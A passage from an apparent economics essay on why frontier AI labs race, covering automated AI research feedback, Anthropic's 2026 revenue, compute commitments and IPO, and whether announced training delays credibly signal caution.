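The study compares Anthropic with its own past, not with its competitors. If OpenAI and Google sped up by the same amount, no lab gained on the others. Faster progress still makes a lead of any given length more valuable. OpenAI's best score rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. At that rate, a three-month lead amounts to four points, and it would amount to eight if every lab moved twice as fast.

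Some of the lead may also be hidden. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Public rankings don't include them, so a rival may not know how far behind it is. In the 1983 model, a follower gives up when it has no hope of catching up, so a follower that can't see the gap has no reason to quit.

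Faster progress is not necessarily self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues use that term for progress that speeds up even if a lab adds no more researchers or computing power. In their model, better algorithms make an AI system more capable, the more capable system adds to research effort, and the extra effort finds better algorithms. The process sustains itself if the strengths of these links multiply to more than one:

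$$1 \times \varepsilon \times 6.5 > 1.$$

The first number, the return to research, is about 1 because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The last is how strongly the index responds to more efficient algorithms. The unknown, $\varepsilon$, is how much one more index point adds to research effort, and it must be at least 15%.

For a rough estimate, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which came out 15 months later and scored 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this figure is very likely too high, but even if it were right, the gain would be only 9% per point, and the product would be a little under 0.6. They add that the return has been rising, so an average over 15 months may understate the current return.

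Later polls are tentative evidence of such a rise. Anthropic staff told METR that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive, double what they had reported for an earlier model a few months before. If research effort had really doubled, Anthropic would have passed the threshold unless the newer model was at least five points better than the earlier one. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence, and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual engineers do, because experiments still take time and computing power.

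The same threshold determines whether leads grow or shrink. Suppose two labs have equal staff and chips and learn nothing from each other, but one lab's algorithms are twice as efficient. Let $E$ be the percentage increase in the flow of new improvements when algorithms become 1% more efficient. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the leader's proportional rate of progress is then $2^{E-1}$ times the follower's. If $E$ is 0.8, the leader progresses 13% more slowly and the follower catches up. If $E$ is 1.2, the leader progresses 15% faster and the gap widens. Progress becomes self-sustaining when $E$ passes 1, so the evidence that $E$ is still below 1 is also evidence that leads don't yet compound through research alone.

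A lead could widen for a while and then stop widening. AI may improve some parts of model training much more than others, and the rest would slow overall progress. Some parts can also improve only so much. Software that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can't get more than twice as efficient. Rapid growth in the use of AI has limits too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. That share must have started below 1%, and it can't grow a hundredfold again. METR saw no major bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident, and its view changed several times during the study.

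A lab that sells access to its best model also lets its competitors use that model for their own research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the research abilities of publicly available models are improving fast. To keep the whole benefit of its best model, the lab would have to withhold it and give up the sales.

### What a racing lab has to believe

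The two labs still have discovery rates of 0.6 and 0.4, but suppose the first lab is unsure whether the next lead will last. If it lasts, the prizes are 100 and 10. If it is like earlier leads, they are 100 and 80. The table gives the smallest danger at which the lab would halve its speed, on the generous assumption that slowing down alone would remove the danger.

| Chance that the next lead lasts | Smallest danger worth slowing for |
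|---|---|
| 0% | 3.7% |
| 25% | 7.6% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 100% | 24% |

In this example, a leader who puts the danger at 10% or more, as Amodei and Musk have, can't justify full speed by the size of the prize. He has to think it fairly likely that the next lead will last, or that slowing only his own lab would remove just part of the danger. Rivals have caught up with every lead since 2024 within months, which gives little support for the first belief. The case for a lasting lead rests on automated research, where the best available calculation falls short of the threshold but the trend is upward. A leader can reasonably believe the next lead will last, but that is a forecast about a kind of lead no lab has yet had.

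A lab could also race for a lead it expects to lose within a few months, if that lead brings in enough money to pay for the next model.

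## Market share, revenue and the need for capital

A lead of even a few weeks may be worth having if it helps pay for the next model. A lab with a better model wins customers. It uses their payments, and money from investors who expect those payments to grow, to buy computing power and train an even better model. Anthropic described the start of this loop in the draft prospectus for its share listing. It wrote that new models drive usage and therefore revenue, and that a lab can't stay at the frontier without a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases, as Wang and Soni report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026).

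The loop can break in several places. Customers may be content with the model they have, or buy through a cloud company that would rather sell them its own model. Revenue may arrive too late to pay for chips ordered a year earlier. Investors can cover the shortfall, but only while they expect growth. A lab short of chips has to choose between serving current customers and training its next model.

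### How much the labs earn

In January, Amodei put Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $10 billion, but the company's prospectus put it at nearly $4.6 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Amodei was probably quoting a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. For a company growing that fast, twelve times its December sales is far more than the year's total.

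Anthropic's revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third, according to the amended filing described in The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*.

OpenAI's accounts are not public. It filed confidentially for a listing in June, but Altman said in September that safety concerns would delay it, as Martin notes. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), a source told Reuters in October that OpenAI had told investors its run rate was $50 billion and projected $70 billion by the end of the year. OpenAI declined to comment.

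| Lab | Latest figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | Revenue for July to September, from its filing |
| OpenAI | $50 billion | Run rate, as reportedly given to investors |
| Google | 950 million | Monthly users of Gemini, not revenue |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue annualizes to $68 billion, which makes it look about a third larger than OpenAI. Part of that gap comes from accounting. When a customer buys a dollar's worth of AI through a cloud partner, Anthropic counts the whole dollar, while OpenAI counts only its share of about 20 cents, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. A lab with $40 billion of direct sales and $10 billion through the cloud would report $50 billion by the first method and $42 billion by the second. Comparing the two labs' reported revenues would therefore give a misleading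 picture of market share.

Google can pay for chips with money from its advertising business, so it depends less on what each new model earns.

### What customers follow

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026 but grew only 47% between the second and third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi attributes most of the slowdown to model quality. Users disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed people. OpenAI told investors that its growth had sped up after Astra.

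That would mean revenue followed quality within a few months. But Astra came out in September, the last month of the quarter, and Anthropic was also short of chips. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) quotes the company's amended filing: "We have consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment". A lab that can't meet demand can grow only as fast as its chip supply, however good its models are.

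Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied the requests that software sends to AI models through Microsoft's Azure cloud and OpenRouter, a service that gives developers one connection to many competing models. The leading models and their makers changed often, and no single model dominated across all uses. Quality seems to matter to customers, but they differ in the kinds of quality they want.

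Low prices attract less usage than one might expect. Open-source models cost about 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence, yet they handled less than 30% of the traffic, according to a passage from the study that whoisnnamdi quotes in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*. Demirer and colleagues also made a preliminary estimate that the short-run price elasticity, which measures how strongly usage responds to price, is just above one. At an elasticity of 1.1, a lab that cut its prices by 10% would gain only about 1% in revenue but have to serve about 12% more usage, which would be difficult if it were short of chips.

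The price of a given level of intelligence has nevertheless fallen roughly a thousandfold, as Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report in a 2026 journal version of the study. Demand for better AI has continued, and firms have used the savings to move to more capable models. The median intelligence score of the models in use, weighted by traffic, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025, according to an extract in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*.

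A lab also needs a way to reach customers. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) describes how Anthropic relies partly on people who use Claude on their own and then push for it at work. Anthropic also sells through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* summarises the company's warning to investors that cloud companies could favour their own models on price, placement or access to computing power. Google doesn't face this risk on its own cloud.

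### How easily customers switch

Fradkin (2025) found that users adopt new models rapidly and that usage stabilizes within weeks. Some releases mainly attracted new users, while others took demand from competing models, and many apps used several models at once. Demirer and colleagues later found that a growing share of firms used more than one model, but most still concentrated on a single one. They interpreted this as experimentation rather than lasting reliance on several models. OpenRouter's customers chose a service that makes switching between models easy, so they may be less loyal than the typical company.

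These findings fit together if firms try new models as they appear and then settle on one. Customers make up their minds within a few weeks of a release. To make them reconsider after that, the lab has to release something else.

Suppose two labs each start with half the market, and every month a tenth of the trailing lab's customers move to the leader. The trailing lab has 42% of the market after seven weeks and 14% after a year. If only 2% of its customers moved each month, it would still have 48% after seven weeks and 39% after a year. When customers switch easily, a lab that stays behind loses them quickly, but it can also win them back quickly if it takes the lead. If the lab with 14% moved ahead, it would have 76% a year later. A lab with plenty of cash could survive such a swing, but one with large fixed costs might not.

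Some of Anthropic's customers could leave quickly. Two of them supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, and neither was bound by a long-term contract, the Los Angeles Times reports. Its revenue has since become less concentrated. The five largest customers supplied about a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026, according to the research firm Sacra (2026).

Sacra also puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending around nine times as much as a year earlier. This doesn't prove loyalty, because a customer can spend nine times as much on Claude and still give a growing share of its AI budget to a rival.

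### Paying for a model that leads for seven weeks

Training is a fixed cost, because a lab pays the same to train a model however many people use it. Suppose a training run costs $2 billion and the model earns an extra $400 million a month, but only while it is the best available. If it leads for seven weeks, about the median lead since 2024, the lab recovers about $640 million. To recover $2 billion, the model would need to lead for five months, or earn an extra $1.24 billion or so a month during a seven-week lead.

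The lab may still train the model to keep its existing customers. Suppose a lab loses $2 billion of ordinary business to its rival if it skips a generation that the rival trains. Training is then worth $2.64 billion to a lab whose rival is training, more than it costs. The table shows the outcomes, in billions of dollars, relative to both labs skipping the generation. The first number is for the lab on the left.

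| | Rival skips | Rival trains |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab skips** | 0, 0 | −2.00, +0.64 |
| **Lab trains** | +0.64, −2.00 | −1.36, −1.36 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma even though neither lab is worried about a catastrophe. Each lab does better by training a new model, whatever the other does, and both spend most of the money on keeping customers who would have stayed if neither had trained. Real models keep earning money after they lose the lead, and a lab can reuse what it learned, so an actual training run may be a better investment than the one in this example.

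Once the lab has spent the $2 billion, the sum no longer affects when it should release the model. If the rival's next release date is fixed, each extra week of testing shortens the lab's lead by a week and costs it about $92 million in lost premium. The lab would test for another week only if it expected the testing to prevent at least that much damage to itself.

### Chips ordered before the revenue exists

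Anthropic usually books most of its computing power 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). At the rate of change since early 2024, a new model would take first place seven to eleven times in that time. The lab therefore has to guess how much customers will want long before it knows how its models will compare with competitors'.

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had ordered too little computing capacity and bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices. It gave this as the main reason for its operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. Ordering too much is also expensive, because Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined $252 billion "regardless of actual usage", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes.

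According to finanzen.at's *Anthropic-IPO* (2026), the final prospectus put Anthropic's total commitments at about $901 billion, almost entirely for computing and infrastructure. Of this, $452 billion falls due by the end of 2030, and $71 billion falls due in the twelve months from 30 September. Anthropic had almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September.

In the listing on 19 November, Anthropic itself sold 956 million shares at $83 each, and it planned to place another $26 billion of shares privately, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Together, the two sales would raise about $105 billion before fees, easily enough to pay the first year's bills.

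Anthropic needs its revenue to grow to meet its later commitments. Those due by the end of 2030 average about $106 billion a year, while third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. If revenue stayed at that level, Anthropic would take in about $290 billion by the end of 2030 and owe $452 billion. Its cash would cover the difference but leave only about $75 billion for more than four years of salaries and all other expenses, with another $449 billion of commitments due after 2030. Dagens PS reports in *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* (2026) that owners hoping for a valuation above $2 trillion relied on forecast revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028.

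Such contracts give a lab a reason to keep racing. If it slows down and loses customers, it has to pay the same bills with less revenue. Anthropic told investors that growth below its expectations could leave it short of cash and raise the risk of default. Its suppliers might fail too, since they may be unable to borrow the money for the chips they have promised.

Some of the money also helps Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX, which owns xAI. It expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which it expected in December 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) quotes the terms. Google is another large supplier. Customers who choose Claude over Grok or Gemini may therefore still help fund those models' successors.

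Anthropic has spent little of its investors' money. By thezvi's account of the S-1, it had raised $141 billion by the end of June and still held almost $132 billion. The capital matters mostly because it makes the lab's promises to suppliers believable. Some suppliers are also investors. The buyers in the private placement were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

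When investors expect less growth, a lab has to sell a larger share of itself to raise the same amount of money. In early October 2026, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion. They lowered this to $1.4–1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and to about $1.2 trillion or $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November, The Paypers reports. To raise $105 billion, the company would have to sell about 5% of itself at a valuation of $2 trillion, but nearly 9% at $1.2 trillion. Anthropic eventually sold shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

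### What Anthropic told investors about safety

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic publicly filed its S-1, the registration statement a company must file before selling shares to the American public. In it, Anthropic warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue. It also disclosed that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to better protect its models against theft. Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the company, quotes both passages and points out that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

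The earlier draft described the same tension inside the lab. Safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled staff, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026), and Anthropic called the returns on its safety investments unclear. In a sample week in July, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research computing power for safety, compared with about 9% for the racing labs in Gan's model.

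Thezvi reads Anthropic's S-1 as saying that the company will accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but will pace its progress only if the whole industry does. Its business plan relies on "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and it says it will lose business to rivals if it fails. Investors therefore have a commercial reason to want a step that Anthropic's leaders say the world may not be ready for.

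The warnings don't establish how much safety could reduce revenue. Companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks, the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News for *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic also told investors it believes the market will reward reliable and secure AI.

The commercial reward for caution may be too small, because careless labs don't bear all the damage they cause. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, from Boston 25 News, reports Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its business. Anthropic's caution therefore also benefits its competitors.

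Anthropic's shareholders can't force it to move faster by voting, because its seven founders control 50.1% of the votes through a special share. Its managers must also weigh profit against the company's public purpose, because it is a public benefit corporation. But investors who dislike a slowdown can sell their shares. A lower share price would make new capital more expensive and reduce the value of employees' shares, which could make researchers easier to hire away.

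### Whether slower releases could pay better

Some commentators think a slowdown would suit the labs financially. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), republished from The Conversation, argues that a pause would let overstretched labs recover their spending and put profits before progress. Better training data are getting harder to find and data centres harder to build, so a pause for safety could also give labs a convenient excuse if their models stopped improving.

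Part of this is supported by the invented training run, in which each lab would be $1.36 billion better off if both skipped a generation than if both trained. A lab short of chips, like Anthropic, might also save money by training less and using the freed chips to serve customers, instead of renting extra capacity at short-term prices. A lab with chips to spare would save less, since it would still have to pay for those it had already ordered.

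Those savings depend on customers staying. Developers outside the agreement, including those in China, would keep improving their models, and customers would have less reason to pay ten times the price of an open-source alternative. The labs would also still need to grow enough to meet commitments that assumed constant releases. EconoTimes notes that expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could hold back smaller and Chinese rivals, in which case a pause would be much more profitable for the participating labs.

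Slowing down alone is still unprofitable. In the example, a lab that skips a generation while its rival trains saves $2 billion and gives up $2.64 billion. Fortune (2026) observed a similar calculation after OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in the summer. The two companies seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety while trying not to slow development so much that customers left for a better model.

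## What releases and delays signal to investors, recruits and rivals

A lab's capital, staff and sales depend partly on what outsiders believe about it. Outsiders can't see how good its unreleased models are or how carefully it tests them, so they infer both from what the lab does in public. That gives the lab a reason to consider how outsiders will interpret its actions.

Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) analysed a similar problem in hiring. In its example, some workers produce 2 and others produce 1, employers can't tell them apart, and education doesn't make anyone more productive. A unit of education costs the less able workers 1 and the abler ones 0.5. If employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else, an abler worker spends 0.75 to gain 1. A less able worker would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain, so only the abler workers study, and employers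 are right to treat education as a sign of ability. If employers asked for less than 1 unit, both groups would study and employers still couldn't tell them apart.

Education in this example is a *costly signal*, an act that conveys information because imitating it would not be worthwhile for a player of another type. Even an expensive act doesn't reveal a player's type if it is equally worthwhile for everyone.

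Releasing a model is good evidence of its capability, since outsiders can test it, but poor evidence that the lab was careful. A withheld model is harder to interpret. In 2019, OpenAI raised concerns about misuse, released a small version of its GPT-2 model and held back the full one for a time (Björkegren, 2025, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*). A lab that calls its model too dangerous to release is claiming both that it is careful and that the model is powerful, and outsiders can't check either claim at the time.

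### What investors learn from a launch

Researchers have tried to use event studies to measure the value of launches, comparing share price movements around a launch date with the usual movements. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares before November 2026, so these studies mostly measure how launches affect other companies' share prices.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) examines 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It ranks listed companies by how closely their share prices had followed growth in AI use. Over the five trading days after a release, the most exposed fifth gained 1.7% more than the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for other factors that explain share returns cuts the difference to 0.9%, which is only weakly significant. The two groups' prices had also started to diverge before the release. The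 most exposed companies included a mobile advertising business and a maker of data storage, so the result is weak evidence of what a lab gains from its own launch.

Smaller studies give mixed results. Terada's *Do OpenAI's Activities Affect Big Tech?* found that the release of ChatGPT had no significant effect on the shares of Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Amazon or Microsoft. Kodali and Gao's *Market Dynamics in Response to AI Breakthroughs* (2024) found a return of 6.66% for 20 leading AI-related companies around the release of GPT-4. Chou, Chen and He's *OpenAI's technological announcements* found that AI-related shares in Taiwan outperformed those of similar companies after OpenAI's announcements.

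A benchmark record may matter less to investors than labs suppose. Björkegren studied US government bonds around 47 model releases and found that long-term yields fell around closed releases and rose around open-weight ones. The reaction didn't vary meaningfully with a model's test score or its distance from the frontier. His results for shares were too noisy to support firm conclusions.

Investors also reacted differently to two strong Chinese models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares their reactions to DeepSeek's R1 and Kimi K3, which the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released in July 2026.

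| Change in price | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 index | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| MiniMax, a Chinese lab | Not available | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI, a Chinese lab | Not available | −35.1% |

DeepSeek reported very low training costs, so investors doubted that labs would need as many chips. Moonshot charged close to frontier prices, and smaller Chinese labs, which now had another strong competitor, lost the most. Futures linked to Anthropic and OpenAI fell by only 1.8% and 5.0%. Taboga warns that none of these figures isolates the effect of a release. Both periods were during an earnings season, and in July 2026 investors were also reacting to a drop in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran.

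Launches can also lower the share prices of companies outside AI. Shares in FactSet, a financial data company, fell 9.1% after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6, Parameter (2026) reports. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), an exploratory study of events early that year, found the sharpest falls among companies whose revenue the new technology most directly threatened.

### Why the need to look like a leader speeds up releases

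A hypothetical lab is about to raise money. Investors think its unreleased model could be worth anything from nothing to $100 billion, with every value equally likely. The lab can wait six months or release the model now, which would reveal its value but cost $10 billion because the lab would skip some testing.

If investors expected every lab to wait, they would value a silent lab at the average, $50 billion. A lab with a model worth $80 billion would then release early, because it would get $70 billion by doing so. Any lab with a model worth more than $60 billion would also release early. Once investors realise this, they value a silent lab at only $30 billion, so labs with models worth more than $40 billion release early too. The process continues until only labs with models worth less than $20 billion wait.

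Four in five labs therefore rush, and the skipped testing costs an average of $8 billion per lab. None of them gains a technical lead. Investors would have learned the same facts six months later, but by then the labs would already have sold their shares.

Credible caution by some labs would reduce the pressure on others to release early, because investors could attribute a delay to safety concerns. If investors believed that half of all labs always wait for safety reasons, whatever their models are worth, the other labs would release early only if their models were worth more than about $52 billion.

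OpenAI seems to have felt this kind of pressure in 2025. *OpenAI's GPT-5 Shines in Coding Tasks* (Palazzolo, 2025), published shortly before GPT-5 launched, reported that the company had been under pressure since November 2024 to show major gains from its next big model. The report doesn't establish that this pressure led OpenAI to launch GPT-5 earlier.

### Recruits, customers and governments

Researchers choosing an employer may take a launch as a sign that a lab has enough chips and that their work will reach the public. Some also look for a lab that is careful. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He gives no figures and has an obvious interest in the story, but rival recruiters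 could contradict him.

Recruits can often learn more about a lab than investors do, because they have friends inside it. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2020) extends Spence's model to include employers who can partly judge ability directly. Some able workers then skip the education that would signal their ability, and the better-informed employers hire them. Likewise, a lab with a strong unreleased model may not need a launch to attract a well-connected researcher, though it may still need one to impress investors.

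Customers can try a model themselves, so their own experience soon matters more than the launch. Taboga reports that Kimi K3 attracted so many customers that Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscriptions. K3's headline scores and prices didn't show its full cost or speed. Moonshot charged roughly half as much per token (a word or fragment of a word) as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 used so many tokens that running the same set of tests on it cost only 29% less. It was also the slowest of the six models Taboga compares. Tech Trenches, whose author programs with Claude, complains that Anthropic's scores rose quickly during a year in which "the newest model was the one I avoided".

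Customers can't easily test how well a lab protects its systems or what it would do with a dangerous model, so a lab's reputation for care could matter more on these questions. Amodei says responsible practices sometimes influence customers as well as recruits.

A lab that withholds a model may hope to convince governments that the technology is dangerous and that the lab can manage it. Anthropic said in April 2026 that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release to the public. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group got access to the model the day Anthropic announced it. An official worried about security would probably learn more from the breach than from the announcement.

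Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei announced the delay of Anthropic's next model in the same essay as his proposals for federal law. A company's support for a rule is easier to believe if the company has already accepted some of the burden the rule would impose. But a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suspected that the pause was a feint because the six weeks would end around the time the new Congress took office.

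### Why a show of strength may not discourage rivals

An impressive launch can persuade a rival to give up only if the rival is already far behind, and none of the leading American labs is. Suppose a rival has to spend $2 billion to stay in a race for a $10 billion prize. It will stay as long as it thinks its chance of winning is above 20%, so a launch that lowers its estimate from 45% to 35% won't drive it out.

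Anthropic's $901 billion of commitments may show resolve better than a launch does, because they make stopping expensive. But a rival that can still afford to compete may respond by ordering more chips.

In the documented cases, launches seem to have spurred rivals more than discouraged them. After DeepSeek R1, American labs released open-weight models of their own, and after Kimi K3 they quickly launched new products, according to Taboga. They may have already planned some of those products, but there is no sign that either launch made them give up.

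A launch can also end a rival's willingness to slow down. In the stag hunt described earlier, a lab should slow down only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. A lab that puts this probability at 70% will slow down. If its rival then launches ahead of schedule and the estimate drops to 60%, the lab does better by racing, even though neither lab's payoffs have changed.

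Promises can't easily restore that confidence. In the same game, a lab that races gets 2.5 if its rival paces and only 2 if its rival also races, so even a lab that intends to race gains by promising to pace. *Signaling in Retrospect and the Informational Structure of Markets* (Spence, 2001) observes that signals needn't be complicated when both sides have the same incentives, but the labs' incentives differ here. A rival needs to see the lab do something it wouldn't do if it planned to race.

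### When a delay is a credible sign of care

A delay could be evidence that a lab is careful if it costs enough to deter a careless lab but not a careful one. Suppose a reputation for care is worth $300 million to any lab, and the added safety is worth another $400 million to a careful lab but nothing to a careless one. The table shows each lab's net gain or loss from delaying.

| Cost of the delay | Careful lab | Careless lab | Who delays |
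|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | +$500 million | +$100 million | Both |
| $500 million | +$200 million | −$200 million | Only the careful lab |
| $800 million | −$100 million | −$500 million | Neither |

Outsiders can tell the careful lab from the careless one only if the delay costs between $300 million and $700 million. If it costs $200 million, the careless lab delays too, because the better reputation is worth more than that. If it costs $500 million, the careful lab delays only because outsiders are watching, since the safety gain alone is worth $400 million.

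The range of delay costs that separates careful labs from careless ones rises with the value of a reputation for care. If that reputation were worth $1 billion, a careless lab would pay $500 million for it, and a delay would have to cost between $1 billion and $1.4 billion to separate the two. A lab about to sell shares or lobby for a law may have a lot to gain from looking careful, so its delays deserve more scepticism.

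All this assumes that the delay is real. A lab that announces a delay but trains on schedule loses nothing unless someone exposes it. If exposure would cost it the $300 million in reputation and a further $1 billion, faking a delay is profitable on average as long as the chance of exposure is below about 23%.

Anthropic said on 30 November 2026 that it had delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see training start. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished one set of models and would spend the time on later stages of their training anyway. Another reader replies that a fake pause would be so egregious that someone would blow the whistle.

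The whistleblower argument is partly right. It seems unlikely that Anthropic invented the delay entirely, because many employees would know if the start date hadn't moved, and the company had already disclosed a delay in its share prospectus. But a whistleblower would have little to expose if Anthropic really had moved the start date and given up almost nothing by doing so. It had recently finished three unreleased models and was short of chips, so it had other uses for the computing power.

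At the invented figure of $92 million for each week of lost lead, a delay that lost Anthropic six weeks at the front would cost about $550 million, which only the careful lab in the example above would accept. If Anthropic lost only two weeks because it put the chips to good use, the cost would be about $184 million, and a careless lab would have delayed too. Outsiders don't know which estimate is closer to the truth.

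### The share price on 30 November

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, from $91.88 to $106.45. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) quotes an estimate that the rise added about $190 billion to the company's value. Too much else happened that day to conclude that investors reward caution.

MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading, so funds that track those indexes had to buy Anthropic shares. Anthropic had sold only about 5% of itself to the public, so a given amount of buying could move the price more than usual. But investors had known about the change since 19 November, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* shows, and index funds' purchases don't guarantee a rise. SpaceX shares fell nearly 7% on the day they joined the Nasdaq 100 in July, according to The Standard's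 *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

An analyst also estimated that Anthropic's revenue run rate could approach $89.1 billion by December, up from $81 billion at the end of October, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*. Investors were also discussing a forthcoming Anthropic announcement about encryption. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) reports that shares in the security companies Palo Alto Networks, Cloudflare and CrowdStrike rose by 8% to 12%.

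The timing doesn't settle the matter. Lotz's report appears to have gone online shortly before trading began, so the opening price could already have reflected the essay. The shares opened at $96.62, about 5% up, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* (2026). Two-thirds of the day's rise came after the open, which is consistent with either index funds and their imitators buying towards the close or investors taking a few hours to digest a long essay.

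An event study can't separate these causes either. The Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45% that day, which leaves about 14 percentage points of Anthropic's gain to explain. A researcher would normally compare that with months of the company's daily price changes, but Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reports that they had risen 10.98% on the previous trading day. That rise came without any announcement of a delay.

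Anyone who had read the prospectus already knew about part of the delay. The essay added the January date and a 14-day wait before Anthropic would use each new frontier model to improve its successors.

The rise suggests that any panic over the announcement was too small to outweigh everything else affecting the share price. The delay may still have lowered the price, since the shares might have risen further without it. If investors welcomed the delay, they may have liked the added security or concluded that a lab able to wait must be well ahead.

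If investors rewarded the delay, it would also be weaker evidence of care. At a market value of about $1.42 trillion, a lasting rise of 0.1% would be worth $1.4 billion to shareholders, nearly three times the $500 million cost in the example, so a careless lab that expected such a rise would delay too. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January, WPXI reports. An extension while the shares were falling and a rival was taking its customers would be stronger evidence, because a careless lab would be less likely to make it.

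## Leading the field in order to set its standards

A lab may also race because it expects the others to adopt the leader's standards. These can be technical formats that let products work together, safety practices that labs take up voluntarily, or laws. This gives the lab a reason to hurry only if leading would give it more influence over at least one of them than it would have from third place.

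### Technical standards

A telephone becomes more useful to its owner as more people get one. Economists call this a *network effect*, and Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro's *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985) models how it changes competition. Buyers in the model choose partly by how many users they expect each product to have, so a firm can win because people expect it to, even if its product is no better.

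Suppose a product is worth $1 to a customer for every million people who can be reached through it. One firm has 10 million users and its rival has 1 million. If the two products don't work together, a new customer values the larger firm's product at $9 more. If they do work together, each is worth $11, and the larger firm can no longer charge extra for its size. Katz and Shapiro find that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility, while smaller firms tend to want it.

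W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) shows how an early lead can become permanent. In its model, buyers arrive one at a time in random order and choose between two technologies. Half prefer each, but any buyer will choose the other if it has enough extra users. If a lead of six users is enough, every buyer after that point picks the leader, and the market is locked in. Two technologies that start level are equally likely to win, but one that starts three users ahead wins 75% of the time, even if buyers would eventually have been better off with the other.

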